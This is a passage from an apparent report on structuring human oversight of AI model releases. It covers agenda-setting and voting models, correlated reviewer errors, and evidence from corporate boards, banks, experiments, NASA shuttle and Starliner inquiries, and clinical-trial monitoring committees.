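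- First director: D, A, B, C
- Second director: B, C, D, A
- Third director: C, D, A, B

All three directors prefer D to A. The chief executive nevertheless gets A by proposing C, then B, then A, and wins each vote by two to one. The directors can work out that a yes vote in any round eventually leads to A and a no vote leads to B, and the first and third directors vote yes because they prefer A to B.

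The agenda setter's trick works only when there is a deadline and the disagreements do not fit on one scale. A launch easily meets the second condition because it involves several issues at once, such as the date, the safeguards and who gets access. If the only disagreement is about strictness, the trick typically fails. It also fails if one person has a veto or if the board can reopen the question without limit. According to the same article, a setter gains by inventing a deadline where none exists, so directors might ask why they have to settle a release by a particular date.

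In all of these models the approver understands the proposal. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026), in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, drop that assumption, which seldom holds for directors who know less than the people who built the AI model. In their example, the proposer has eight workable options, and the approver can evaluate the chosen one only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, the approver has to consider why the proposer chose it. The proposer chooses an option that is good for both sides in about 84% of cases, but an approver who cannot evaluate it accepts about 17% of the time, so 34% of proposals pass overall. Both sides would do better if someone drew one of the eight options at random.

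The trap leads to needless restraints when a distrustful board reviews releases, and prevents needed ones when distrustful executives review restraints. Both sides may be better off if the approver can evaluate more proposals, mainly because more good proposals then pass. A broad menu of options can also help, but a narrow one may make acceptance even less likely.

### One approval or two

The agenda-setter model is about people who want different things, but reviewers who want the same thing can still disagree because they make mistakes. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz modelled this in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) by comparing a hierarchy, in which every reviewer in a series must approve a project, with a polyarchy, in which reviewers work in parallel and any one of them can approve it. The hierarchy lets fewer bad projects through but also rejects more good ones.

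Suppose the project is a restraint and two reviewers judge it independently. Each approves a warranted restraint with probability 0.8 and an unwarranted one with probability 0.2. If both must approve, a warranted restraint passes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If one approval is enough, a warranted restraint fails only when both reviewers reject it, with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

| Rule | Warranted restraints that pass | Unwarranted restraints that pass |
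|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 20% |
| Both must agree | 64% | 4% |
| Either suffices | 96% | 36% |

Which rule is better depends on how often restraints are warranted and on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Call the cost of a missed restraint M and the cost of a needless one N, and let p be the share of cases that warrant restraint. Changing the rule from "both must agree" to "either suffices" catches another 32% of the warranted cases, which saves 0.32 × p × M on average. It also adds needless restraints in 32% of the other cases, which costs 0.32 × (1 − p) × N. The change is worthwhile if

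M / N > (1 − p) / p

If half of all cases warrant restraint, "either suffices" is better when a missed restraint does more harm than a needless one. If one case in ten warrants restraint, a missed restraint has to do more than nine times as much harm as a needless one, and if one in a hundred does, more than 99 times as much.

Suppose 10 of 100 decisions warrant restraint. If both reviewers must agree to a restraint, the developer can expect 3.6 missed restraints and 3.6 needless ones. If either reviewer's approval is enough, it can expect 0.4 missed and 32.4 needless. If a missed restraint does 20 times as much harm as a needless one, the total harm, measured in needless restraints, is 75.6 under the first rule and 40.4 under the second. If it does only 5 times as much harm, the totals are 21.6 and 34.4, and requiring agreement is better.

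Both ratios could apply to the same model. Outsiders bear much of the harm from a missed restraint, so the ratio might be 20 for society but 5 for the company. A board that minimises the company's own losses would then require both reviewers to agree to a restraint, although the public would be safer, and better off overall, if either reviewer could impose it.

The tidy formula depends on the reviewers being equally accurate in both directions. If each backs a warranted restraint with probability a and an unwarranted one with probability b, the right-hand side becomes

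(1 − p) / p × b(1 − b) / [a(1 − a)]

If one case in ten warrants restraint and reviewers are reluctant to raise alarms (a = 0.6, b = 0.05), "either suffices" is the better rule once a missed restraint does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a needless one. If reviewers raise alarms readily (a = 0.95, b = 0.4), that ratio has to exceed about 45. A developer therefore needs to know how its reviewers behave before it chooses the rule. This will be hard to learn, because a restraint that prevents an accident often leaves no proof that it was warranted.

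The default matters here too. If a model is held back unless both reviewers approve its release, either one can impose the restraint by refusing. As the last row of the table shows, 96% of dangerous models then stay inside the company, as do 36% of safe ones. Requiring two approvals therefore holds back more models when the approvals are for a release, and fewer when they are for a restraint.

More reviewers can reduce both kinds of mistake. If two out of three must back a restraint, about 90% of warranted restraints and about 10% of unwarranted ones pass, and both rates are better than a single reviewer's. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) extended their model to such committees in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, asking how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require, given that every review uses resources. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes later work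 on structures between the two extremes, which also found better combinations of errors but required consulting more people. The predictions have some empirical support outside safety. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) cites a test by Felipe Csaszar on mutual funds. Fund managers make many similar decisions and see the returns, so their mistakes are much easier to count than a safety committee's.

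A developer can also use different rules for starting a restraint and for extending it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single national project to build highly capable AI, would let any member of staff worried about an imminent and extreme risk trigger an initial halt. Longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval. The break-even formula supports this. A needless halt of a few hours does little harm, so the ratio M / N is high and one person's judgement should be enough. A needless halt of three months does much more harm, which strengthens the case for requiring agreement.

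There is a limit to how many people can hold such a power if they use it carelessly. If ten people each independently halt safe work 20% of the time, at least one will halt it in 89% of cases. If each halts it 1% of the time, at least one will do so in just under 10% of cases.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

These calculations assume that the reviewers judge independently. If the second reviewer always copies the first, both rules let through 80% of warranted restraints and 20% of unwarranted ones, the same as a single reviewer, and the second signature only adds delay. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), a model of organisations of people and AI agents, gives each AI reviewer a fixed probability of copying the previous decision. If the second reviewer in the example copies half the time, requiring both to agree lets through 72% of warranted restraints and 12% of unwarranted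 ones. The break-even ratio stays the same, but the choice between the rules matters half as much.

Reviewers can also make the same mistakes without copying each other, for instance because they all rely on the same flawed test. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, added shared errors to Sah and Stiglitz's model. They then measured these errors in 174,384 votes by 28 language models on whether claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers were correct. When the same model judged an item several times, the median correlation between its underlying errors was 1.00, and a majority of three such votes was hardly better than one vote. Between openly available models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6.

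At that level, adding reviewers soon stops helping. In Li and Hai's simplest model, a majority of infinitely many reviewers who are each right 80% of the time would still be wrong in about 14% of cases, compared with 20% for one reviewer. If their errors were independent, the error rate would fall to zero. Shared errors also mean that requiring unanimous approval blocks fewer bad proposals, and allowing any one reviewer to approve passes fewer good ones, than if errors were independent. If errors are more closely linked on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can even be weaker evidence of quality than a split vote.

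Li and Hai studied language models on routine tasks, not people deciding about dangerous systems. Still, a board committee that reads only the internal safety group's summary is in much the same position as the correlated reviewers, and will tend to miss whatever the group missed. The committee's approval would be more informative if it had its own testers, used a different set of tests, or recorded a judgement before seeing the group's recommendation.

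### What the models leave out

Romer and Rosenthal analysed a single vote under certainty, and said they set aside coalitions and bargaining over time to isolate the effect of controlling the agenda. Inside a company, however, the same people meet again over the next model. A board might refuse a release it would otherwise narrowly accept, because a reputation for strictness will bring it better proposals next time. Cameron and McCarty discuss reputation as one extension of the basic veto model. A safety group also has a reputation to protect. If it calls for three restraints that turn out to be unnecessary, executives may discount the fourth, so the group may keep quiet about borderline cases to preserve its credibility for serious ones.

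The worked example also treats the ideals as fixed, as if the chief executive simply preferred weak restraints. Much of the disagreement about a real AI model is about facts, such as whether its safeguards will hold, and new test results may bring the two sides' ideals closer together. When they do, gathering evidence is more useful than changing the procedure.

Competition can move the ideals the other way. If a rival is about to release a similar model, the chief executive's ideal may fall from 2 to 1 and the board's from 7 to 5. With the chief executive proposing and a default of 0, the outcome drops to 1. Under a full-stop default it also drops to 1, from 4, because a board whose ideal is 5 will accept anything on the scale to avoid a full stop. For reviewers, competition makes each needless restraint more damaging and, if the rival's model is just as dangerous, reduces the harm that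 one company's restraint can prevent. Both effects lower M / N and favour requiring agreement before restraining, at a time when the danger to the public may be greatest.

The screening models also leave out whether a restraint gets proposed at all. Suppose staff put forward only half of the warranted restraints, because they fear for their careers or do not know whom to tell. If one reviewer's approval is enough, the developer then adopts 48% of the warranted restraints. If staff put all of them forward, it would adopt 64% even if both reviewers had to approve.

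## Experiments and studies of company boards

Models like these need checking against what real boards do, but no trial has compared AI developers that separate proposing from ratifying with developers that do not. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary companies, banks and laboratory games, and nearly all of it is about money.

### What reaches the boardroom

Researchers seldom see what happens in board meetings. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) is based on the complete minutes of 402 board and board committee meetings at eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes cover one year for each company, between 2007 and 2009. Schwartz-Ziv coded 2,459 items by hand, 1,422 of which ended in a decision.

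Management gave the board more than one option in only 1% of those decisions, and the figure was below 5% in every company. Ordinary board business is therefore close to a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Directors sometimes asked for alternatives, but they usually wanted management to say which one it preferred. In one company, the parties preparing the accounts could not agree on assumptions that would change the results dramatically, and asked the board to choose between two sets. The directors told them to settle it among themselves, and took a stand only after several months, when they had no other choice. A safety committee might react the same way if the safety group and the product team brought it conflicting interpretations of the same test.

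Some important decisions never came to the board as proposals. One chief executive had to find a new strategic partner for his company. He kept the board informed about the negotiations, chose the partner himself and then explained his choice to the directors. They approved only the legal papers, two meetings later. If a developer's rules do not list the decisions that need approval, a chief executive could start using a new model internally and tell the safety committee only afterwards.

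Chinese companies have a similar pattern. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, cite a survey of 204 listed companies in which chairmen put 88% of proposals on the agenda. Management, large shareholders and other insiders sponsored the remaining 12%. Letting an internal safety group propose a restraint directly to the board would depart from this practice, probably more than adding another independent director would.

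### When directors object

The Israeli boards voted against management's proposal in 0.9% of decisions and partly against it in another 1.5%, or about one decision in forty altogether. The rate was 1% for business matters and 4.5% each for finance and personnel. About a quarter of the decisions were formalities, such as approving minutes, and excluding them raises the overall rate only to about 3%.

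Much of the disagreement between directors and chief executives does not appear in votes. In two of the companies, the board thought the chief executive's proposed budget needed large cuts. One board demanded a new budget, and its vote counts as a disagreement. In the other company, the chief executive replied that he saw the board's interference as close to a vote of no confidence. The directors then approved his original budget, so they appear in the data as agreeing with him.

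These boards asked for more information on 8% of items and took the initiative on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or declined to follow management's proposal. At least two of the four chief executives who left or were leaving had been forced out, although outsiders could not have known it. One of them had stopped giving the board his company's operating figures as they got worse. The friendly-board model predicts this kind of withholding from an executive whose job is at risk.

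Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that, after they adjusted for who attended, the odds of a vote against management were less than a quarter as high in full board meetings as in committees. Groups with more executive experience opposed management more often, while those with a higher share of outside directors opposed it less often. These results fit the idea of giving safety decisions to a small committee that knows the business, but they are fragile because they rest on about 35 votes in eleven companies and because committees and full boards handle different business.

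The companies were also unusual in that ministers appointed the directors, who were paid between $185 and $350 a meeting and whose reappointment did not depend on results. The minutes do not cover private conversations, in which a chief executive may learn what the board will accept. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect better-paid directors to be more active, but note that interviews with directors of large American companies had found a similar reluctance to confront the chief executive.

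Directors who object can suffer for it. Since 2004, listed companies in China have had to disclose how each independent director votes, and Jiang and colleagues collected every dissent they could find from then until 2012. They counted abstentions as dissent and found 859 contested proposals. They estimate that dissent occurred in about 0.6% of board meetings. In about two-thirds of cases, only one director objected.

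Jiang and colleagues compared directors who voted on the same proposal, which rules out differences between companies or proposals as explanations for who dissented. Directors dissented more often if they were younger, had more press coverage or sat on more boards. Lawyers were the most likely to dissent. Chief executives and chairmen of other companies were the least likely, which seems to conflict with the Israeli finding about executive experience. Directors with social ties to the company's leaders, such as having attended the same university at about the same time, also dissented less.

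Chinese rules limit independent directors to two three-year terms, so a first-term director still has a reappointment to lose. A first-term director's odds of dissenting were about 0.8 times those of a second-term colleague voting on the same proposal. First-term directors had reason to be cautious, since 44.6% of dissenters won reappointment, compared with 55.6% of the others. A developer could remove this pressure by giving safety committee members a single long term, or by letting someone other than the chief executive decide who stays.

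It is less clear whether objecting helps directors' careers. Jiang and colleagues found that dissenters went on to gain more seats on other boards and were less likely to suffer regulatory penalties. By contrast, Du, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, studied the opinions that Chinese independent directors publish on major decisions and found that directors who spoke up tended to lose board seats, even though investors appeared to value them. One explanation they offer is that companies that prefer lax monitoring avoid hiring such directors. Fear of punishment seems to make directors more willing to object. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties*, a study in *Management Science*, found that directors voted against management more often after a regulator had penalised someone in their network for negligence.

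Companies passed 92% of the proposals that drew dissent, which is unsurprising when a typical board had nine directors and only three were independent. But the votes were public, and outsiders reacted to them. The companies' shares fell by 2.0% to 2.6% relative to the market in the weeks around the announcement, newspapers covered the companies several times as much as usual, and banks lent them less afterwards. The Chinese securities regulator almost always opened an investigation. An outvoted member of a safety committee might therefore have some effect if the company has to publish the vote, but how much would depend on whether anyone outside could act on it, as the regulator could.

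### Risk officers and committees in banks

Banks are a closer comparison in one respect, because their traders and executives can profit from risks whose losses come later and fall partly on others. Many banks have a chief risk officer and a board risk committee, both of which oversee risk across the company. These roughly correspond to an AI developer's internal safety group and board safety committee.

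Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. Four of its six parts concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two record whether any independent member of the board's risk committee had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than the average bank's risk committee.

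The study's main measure of risk is tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7%. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index of risk controls had tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower the following year, depending on the comparison. A 13.2% reduction would lower the average fall from 4.7% to about 4.1%. Banks with stronger controls before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008.

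A bank whose directors dislike risk may hire a powerful risk officer and also avoid dangerous mortgages. It will then do well in a crisis even if the officer never stops anything, which would make controls look more useful than they are. Controls could also look less useful than they are, because a bank that plans to take large risks has more need of a good risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of both biases after Russia's 1998 financial crisis. The banks that had suffered most had weaker controls in the following years and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly stable and shapes its controls.

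The link between controls and tail risk remains when each bank is compared with itself in other years, which rules out a constant attitude to risk as the explanation. This comparison does not rule out a change of attitude, as when a new chief executive sells the risky business and promotes the risk officer in the same year. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli used the fact that most banks tightened their controls between 1998 and 2000. For each of these banks, they used the average change among other banks of similar size to predict the bank's own later controls, and found that stronger predicted controls went with lower risk. The method assumes that the changes at those other banks had no other connection with the bank's later risk, which is debatable because banks of the same size face similar markets and supervisors. The prediction was also rather weak in the longer run of data. Ellul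 and Yerramilli claim only that changing attitudes to risk cannot account for the whole result.

Ellul and Yerramilli also cannot say which part of the index matters. In the crisis years, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with an experienced and active board committee, while higher profits were associated with a well-paid risk officer. When they compared each bank with itself over the full period, neither part alone had a statistically significant link to tail risk. Having a risk officer was clearly not enough, because by 2008 every bank in the sample had one. Ellul and Yerramilli considered the possibility that banks appoint risk officers to please supervisors, without giving the officers real power. An AI developer could do the same with a safety group.

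Evidence on reporting lines bears more directly on who should ratify restraints. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared up to 372 American banks in 2007 and 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had higher share returns and return on equity than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or another manager. The usual markers of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly made no difference or were associated with worse results. Reporting directly to the board may have given directors information that independence alone did not. But banks whose directors already worried about risk are more likely to set up such a reporting line, so the causal problem is at least as serious here.

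Board members' knowledge also seems to matter. Hau and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, describe their earlier finding that German banks with more competent supervisory boards lost less in the financial crisis. That finding has prompted many studies of other countries and periods. The German boards supervise a separate board of managers, so the finding concerns people who oversee and approve rather than run the bank.

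None of these bank studies records who could veto a trade or how often anyone did. They support giving risk staff status and access to the board, and appointing directors who understand the subject. They offer much less evidence on whether veto power adds to those measures. They also measure success mostly by outcomes for the bank and its shareholders, not by harm to outsiders.

### Authority and blame in the laboratory

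Experiments avoid the problem of self-selected firms because the researchers set the rules and payoffs. In *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013), people played a game based on Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority. The principal could keep the right to choose a project or give that right to the agent, and both could work to find out which projects were good.

Principals often kept the right to decide even when they would have earned more by giving it up. Those in control tended to work harder than was worthwhile, while many subordinates worked less than was in their own financial interest. Von Siemens, who ran a similar experiment with two colleagues, interprets both sets of results as largely confirming the predicted trade-off between control and initiative, while also showing some behavioural quirks.

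The reluctance to give up authority suggests that a chief executive may refuse to share the power to approve releases even when sharing it would benefit the company. A board that wants an independent ratifier should probably write that role into the company's rules, because an executive who delegates by choice can take the power back. The findings about effort suggest that a safety committee with the right to decide may study its cases harder than its rewards alone would predict. But a safety group that can only advise may investigate too little, even if the company pays it for good evidence. The loss could be large, because the group is often the only body looking for reasons to hold a model back.

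Separating the roles may also change who gets the blame. The economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested this in *Shifting the Blame* (2012). One player could divide money fairly or unfairly, or leave the choice to a second player. An unfair division benefited both of them at the expense of two others, who might then get the chance to punish. When the second player chose the unfair division, most of the punishment fell on that player rather than on the one who had delegated.

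An executive who expects trouble therefore has a reason to let a committee make the final decision, because if a release goes wrong, the executive can point to the committee's approval. Fear of blame might make the committee more careful, or make it demand so much evidence that it holds back safe models. The experiment does not show how people divide blame between someone who recommends and someone who approves, because only one player in the game made the choice. A company can limit the problem by recording who recommended what and on what evidence, and judging both parties once the results are known.

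Both experiments leave out important features of the AI case. The stakes were small, and nobody was deciding whether to accept the risk of a rare disaster. In *The Lure of Authority*, one party or the other made the decision, and there was no separate stage for refusing a finished proposal. The experiments are better evidence about how people react to having or lacking power than about which procedure a developer should adopt.

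### What a low rejection rate can mean

Cameron and McCarty's warning against judging a veto by how often it is used also applies to the Israeli boards. Suppose management prepares 100 releases, 20 of which a careful reviewer would refuse. A passive committee approves all 100. If the committee is strict, management might fix 18 of the bad ones before submitting them and wrongly expect the other two to pass, and the committee would refuse those two. The rejection rates are 0% and 2%, but the strict committee lets through 20 fewer bad releases.

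A third company could have equally few refusals because its executives are careful and would have repaired the releases even without a committee. A good safety record with few refusals therefore does not prove that the committee contributed anything. The bank studies have the same causal problem.

The Chinese votes offer weak evidence that managers anticipate refusal. First-term directors dissented less than second-term directors when both voted on the same proposal, but across different boards the difference disappeared and may even have reversed slightly. Jiang and colleagues suggest that managers hold back dubious proposals when they face directors who are ready to object, so those directors have less to object to. This is plausible, particularly because public dissent was so damaging to the company, but companies with different directors may also differ in other ways. The Israeli minutes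 show a board giving way under pressure in at least one case. Evidently managers sometimes hold back proposals and boards sometimes give way, but an outsider cannot tell from the overall rejection rate which is more common.

Dated launch plans, early drafts of safety cases and a list of withdrawn proposals would be the best evidence of what management first intended. They would show whether releases became safer before they reached the committee, and messages between the teams might show why. If a product team added a safeguard because "the committee will never pass this", the committee influenced the release without voting. These records become less reliable once people know that someone is counting the changes, because management can add risks to its first draft that it always meant to remove.

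A change in the committee is another way to test its influence. If a company replaces two lenient members with strict ones, or gives an advisory committee the power to reject proposals, rejections should rise for a while and then fall as management learns the new standard and improves its proposals. If neither the rejections nor the proposals change, the committee probably has little influence, or management was already meeting the stricter standard. Comparing the company with a similar one whose committee stayed the same would help rule out other causes, such as a new law or a frightening incident.

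Outside experts could also check the approvals directly. They would receive the files from a random sample of past cases, without being told the result, and say what they would have decided. If they would have refused many releases that the committee approved, its low rejection rate is a bad sign. A company could also give the committee a safety case with a deliberate, serious flaw and see whether anyone notices. This tests the committee's competence as well as its willingness to object. It is a stronger test than counting the committee's questions, because a committee can ask for more information at every meeting and still miss the flaw.

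Large companies make hundreds of board decisions a year, but an AI developer may release only a handful of important models. A committee with a 2.5% chance of refusing each release, roughly the Israeli rate, has a 60% chance of approving 20 in a row. At a 10% refusal rate, the chance is still 12%. Even a published voting record, which OpenAI's committee does not provide, would therefore be weak evidence by itself of how strict a committee is. The drafts and dissents behind those decisions would be better evidence than the count.

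## Case reports from spaceflight, aviation, drilling and clinical trials

An official inquiry after a disaster can obtain the original recommendation, the argument over it, and the names of the people who never heard about it. Companies seldom publish these details. But nobody sets up an inquiry when managers overrule an engineer and the rocket flies safely, so inquiry reports are better evidence of how a procedure can fail than of how often it does.

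### Challenger: an objection that never reached the top

The space shuttle Challenger broke up just over a minute after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. The contractor Morton Thiokol made the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the decision to launch, mostly from the testimony of those involved.

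On paper, NASA could not launch until a series of people had approved. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and project managers at Marshall and other centres reviewed the certificates. The shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, then had to approve the launch, followed by the associate administrator for space flight, Jesse Moore. The last of these reviews took place on 15 January. After that, the default was in effect to launch, because managers regarded the shuttle as ready and asked staff to speak up if anything new arose.

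Thiokol's engineers raised concerns on 27 January, when they learned that the forecast for launch time the next morning was about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest earlier flight the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had got past some of them. In a telephone conference that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, told NASA that he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice.

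George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not recommend launching over the contractor's objection. Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto, and the launch depended on Thiokol changing its mind. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, disputed the engineers' reading of the data. At some point that night he also complained that they were proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April.

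Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer privately, but the discussion at Thiokol lasted about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager in the room, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer".

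The engineers' evidence was incomplete, so the decision depended on which side had to prove its case. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger, and gas had also got past a seal on a flight launched at 75°F. In an ordinary readiness review, such doubts would have counted against launching, because the contractor had to show that its rocket was ready. Lund testified that on that night "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and his team could not do it. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that nobody could have. Five of the seals held on the day, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

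The people with the authority to stop the launch never took part in this argument. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to pass it up to Aldrich. Mulloy spoke to Aldrich by telephone at about 11:30 that night, but only about the weather facing the ships that would recover the boosters. He thought the seals were a matter for his own level and had been resolved there. At 5 a.m., Reinartz and Mulloy told Marshall's director that there had been a concern and that everyone now agreed. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched had they known all the facts. Witnesses have every reason to say after an accident that they would have stopped the launch, but these officials never had the chance to decide whether Thiokol's objection should stop it.

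An earlier restraint had already become ineffective in much the same way. After finding damage to a seal in 1985, Mulloy placed a formal constraint on later launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. Aldrich and Moore knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. The Rogers Commission wrote that NASA and Thiokol came to treat the faulty joint as "an acceptable flight risk". A developer whose product team can waive a safety threshold could gradually come to accept risks in the same way, using each exception to justify the next.

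Another layer of approval above Moore would have changed nothing, because no proposal to delay the launch reached him. A rule that any objection to a release goes to the final approver, even if the objector later withdraws it, would have helped more. By midnight, "Thiokol recommends launch" was an accurate summary, but it left out nearly everything Moore needed to know, so the approver also needs to hear directly from the person who objected.

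### Columbia and the independent technical authority

The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office that would report directly to NASA's administrator and have direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office in July 1986 but did not give its head that authority. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), safety staff at NASA's centres still got most of their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. Congress's auditors criticised this in 1990, but NASA did not change it.

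On 16 January 2003, insulating foam struck the shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. The damaged wing failed during re-entry sixteen days later, and all seven astronauts died. Engineers assessing the strike had asked for pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit. Programme managers refused because they saw no sign of a safety problem, so the engineers had to prove that a problem existed without the pictures that might have shown it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that NASA had "inverted this burden of proof".

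NASA had told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but they found that this was not true in practice. Safety staff attended the relevant meetings and said almost nothing. The engineers' 40-minute briefing had shrunk to a three-minute item by the time it reached the mission managers. The fact that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the test data appeared at the very bottom of one of the briefing's slides. Other engineers described their worries in e-mails that never reached those managers.

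The investigators traced much of this to the shuttle programme's control over schedule, cost, safety, technical requirements and exceptions to those requirements. The journalist Warwick reported that board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The programme had accumulated more than 3,200 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and more than a third had gone unreviewed for ten years.

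The board recommended an independent technical authority, a body of engineers who would control the safety requirements and have the sole power to grant waivers. It would decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. This goes further than a right to object, because the programme would have to meet standards that it could neither write nor relax. A similar body in an AI company would control the capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each, and product executives would have to apply to it for exceptions.

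The investigators took the idea largely from the US Navy. Its nuclear propulsion programme had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, kept technical authority separate from programme management, and gave its director a term of at least eight years. They also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the Air Force. Launches it verified failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. Neither example isolates the effect of independence, because the Navy also trained its people intensively and protected its budget, and the Air Force and commercial customers may have flown different rockets.

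An earlier task force had proposed giving an independent safety body one of "three keys" to each launch. NASA and its main contractor would hold the other two, and any of the three could stop the launch. The investigators did not think this was a perfect solution, but they agreed that an independent body should be able to halt preparations.

Under a further recommendation of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA had to produce a plan for the new authority before the shuttle could fly again. In August 2004 NASA appointed Admiral Walter Cantrell to lead it. Under the initial scheme, the chief engineer delegated authority over particular systems or disciplines to individual experts called warrant holders. They did not report to programme managers, and a central fund paid them for this work. On questions of human safety they had the same authority as a programme manager, and headquarters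 settled disagreements. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) described full implementation as the biggest challenge facing the chief engineer, Rex Geveden, though by then even the most junior employee could reach him with a complaint in no more than two steps.

The arrangement lasted only until early 2006, when a new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved technical authority from the warrant holders into NASA's existing engineering departments. These had their own line to the administrator, separate from the programmes'. Before a flight, the technical authority would certify that the requirements were good enough for safety, the programme manager would certify that the programme had met them, and the safety office would check the programme manager's claim. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* presents the later system, with separate authorities for engineering, safety and health, as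 carrying out the Columbia recommendation. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* keeps the technical authorities' chain of command separate from the programmes' in both organisation and funding. However, NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) records that in 2017 the agency saw a need to examine whether it was still doing what the Columbia investigators had intended.

A recent test of the system went badly. In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule lost thrusters while carrying two astronauts to the International Space Station. In February 2026, NASA released a report on its investigation of the flight, and its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency had let its wish to have two companies able to carry crews influence engineering and operational decisions. Aerospace America reported that the investigators found this wish had at times overridden technical concerns. According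 to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, the investigators also described safety engineers being berated and dissent being ignored.

NASA eventually brought the capsule home empty, so it made the most important decision cautiously. But it had not at first classified the flight as a mishap, although the cost was more than a hundred times the threshold for the most serious class. Isaacman attributed this to concern for the programme's reputation. The Columbia investigators had wanted an independent body to make this kind of judgement. AI developers face the same problem when they decide whether an odd test result is an "incident".

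### Clinical trials: the proposer knows more than the decider

Medical researchers usually make decisions about stopping under calmer conditions. In many large trials, neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug and who is getting the placebo. A data monitoring committee (DMC), a group of outside experts, periodically reviews the accumulating results and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. WCG's *DMC Best Practices* (2022) explains that the committee is often the only one to see unblinded results, meaning results sorted by treatment. The sponsor, usually a drug company or public agency, makes the final decision. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Guidance for Clinical Trial Sponsors* notes that many sponsors delegate much of their decision-making to a steering committee or a contractor.

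Morgan Lewis' *FDA Releases Guidance on Data Monitoring Committees for Clinical Trial Management* (2024) says that a trial's sponsor sets up the data monitoring committee, but the committee must be independent of the sponsor. The usual rules exclude the sponsor's employees, the trial's own investigators and anyone with a significant financial interest in the result. They also keep interim comparisons from the sponsor, who might otherwise change the trial in response. Much of this is custom and advice. Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) says that FDA regulations require a committee only for certain emergency research in which patients cannot give consent. FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), is non-binding.

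In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the sponsor has formal authority and the committee has most of the real authority. A sponsor that has not seen the results has little basis for rejecting a recommendation to stop, and would look reckless if it did so and patients then died. The managers at Thiokol, by contrast, had seen the same charts as the engineers and felt able to reinterpret them.

Researchers also decide before a trial begins how much evidence would justify stopping it early. If they test the results five times, each time with a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, the overall risk is about 14%. Stopping boundaries correct for this. Under a scheme that the statistician Stuart Pocock published in 1977, a trial with five equally spaced looks stops if the p-value falls below about 0.016 at any of them. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the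 treatment had no effect. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts stricter, at about 0.000005 for the first look, and rises to 0.008 at the third and 0.04 at the last, so that only overwhelming results end a trial early. Many committees accept weaker evidence for stopping because of harm than because of benefit. They treat the boundaries as guidelines and also weigh side effects and data quality.

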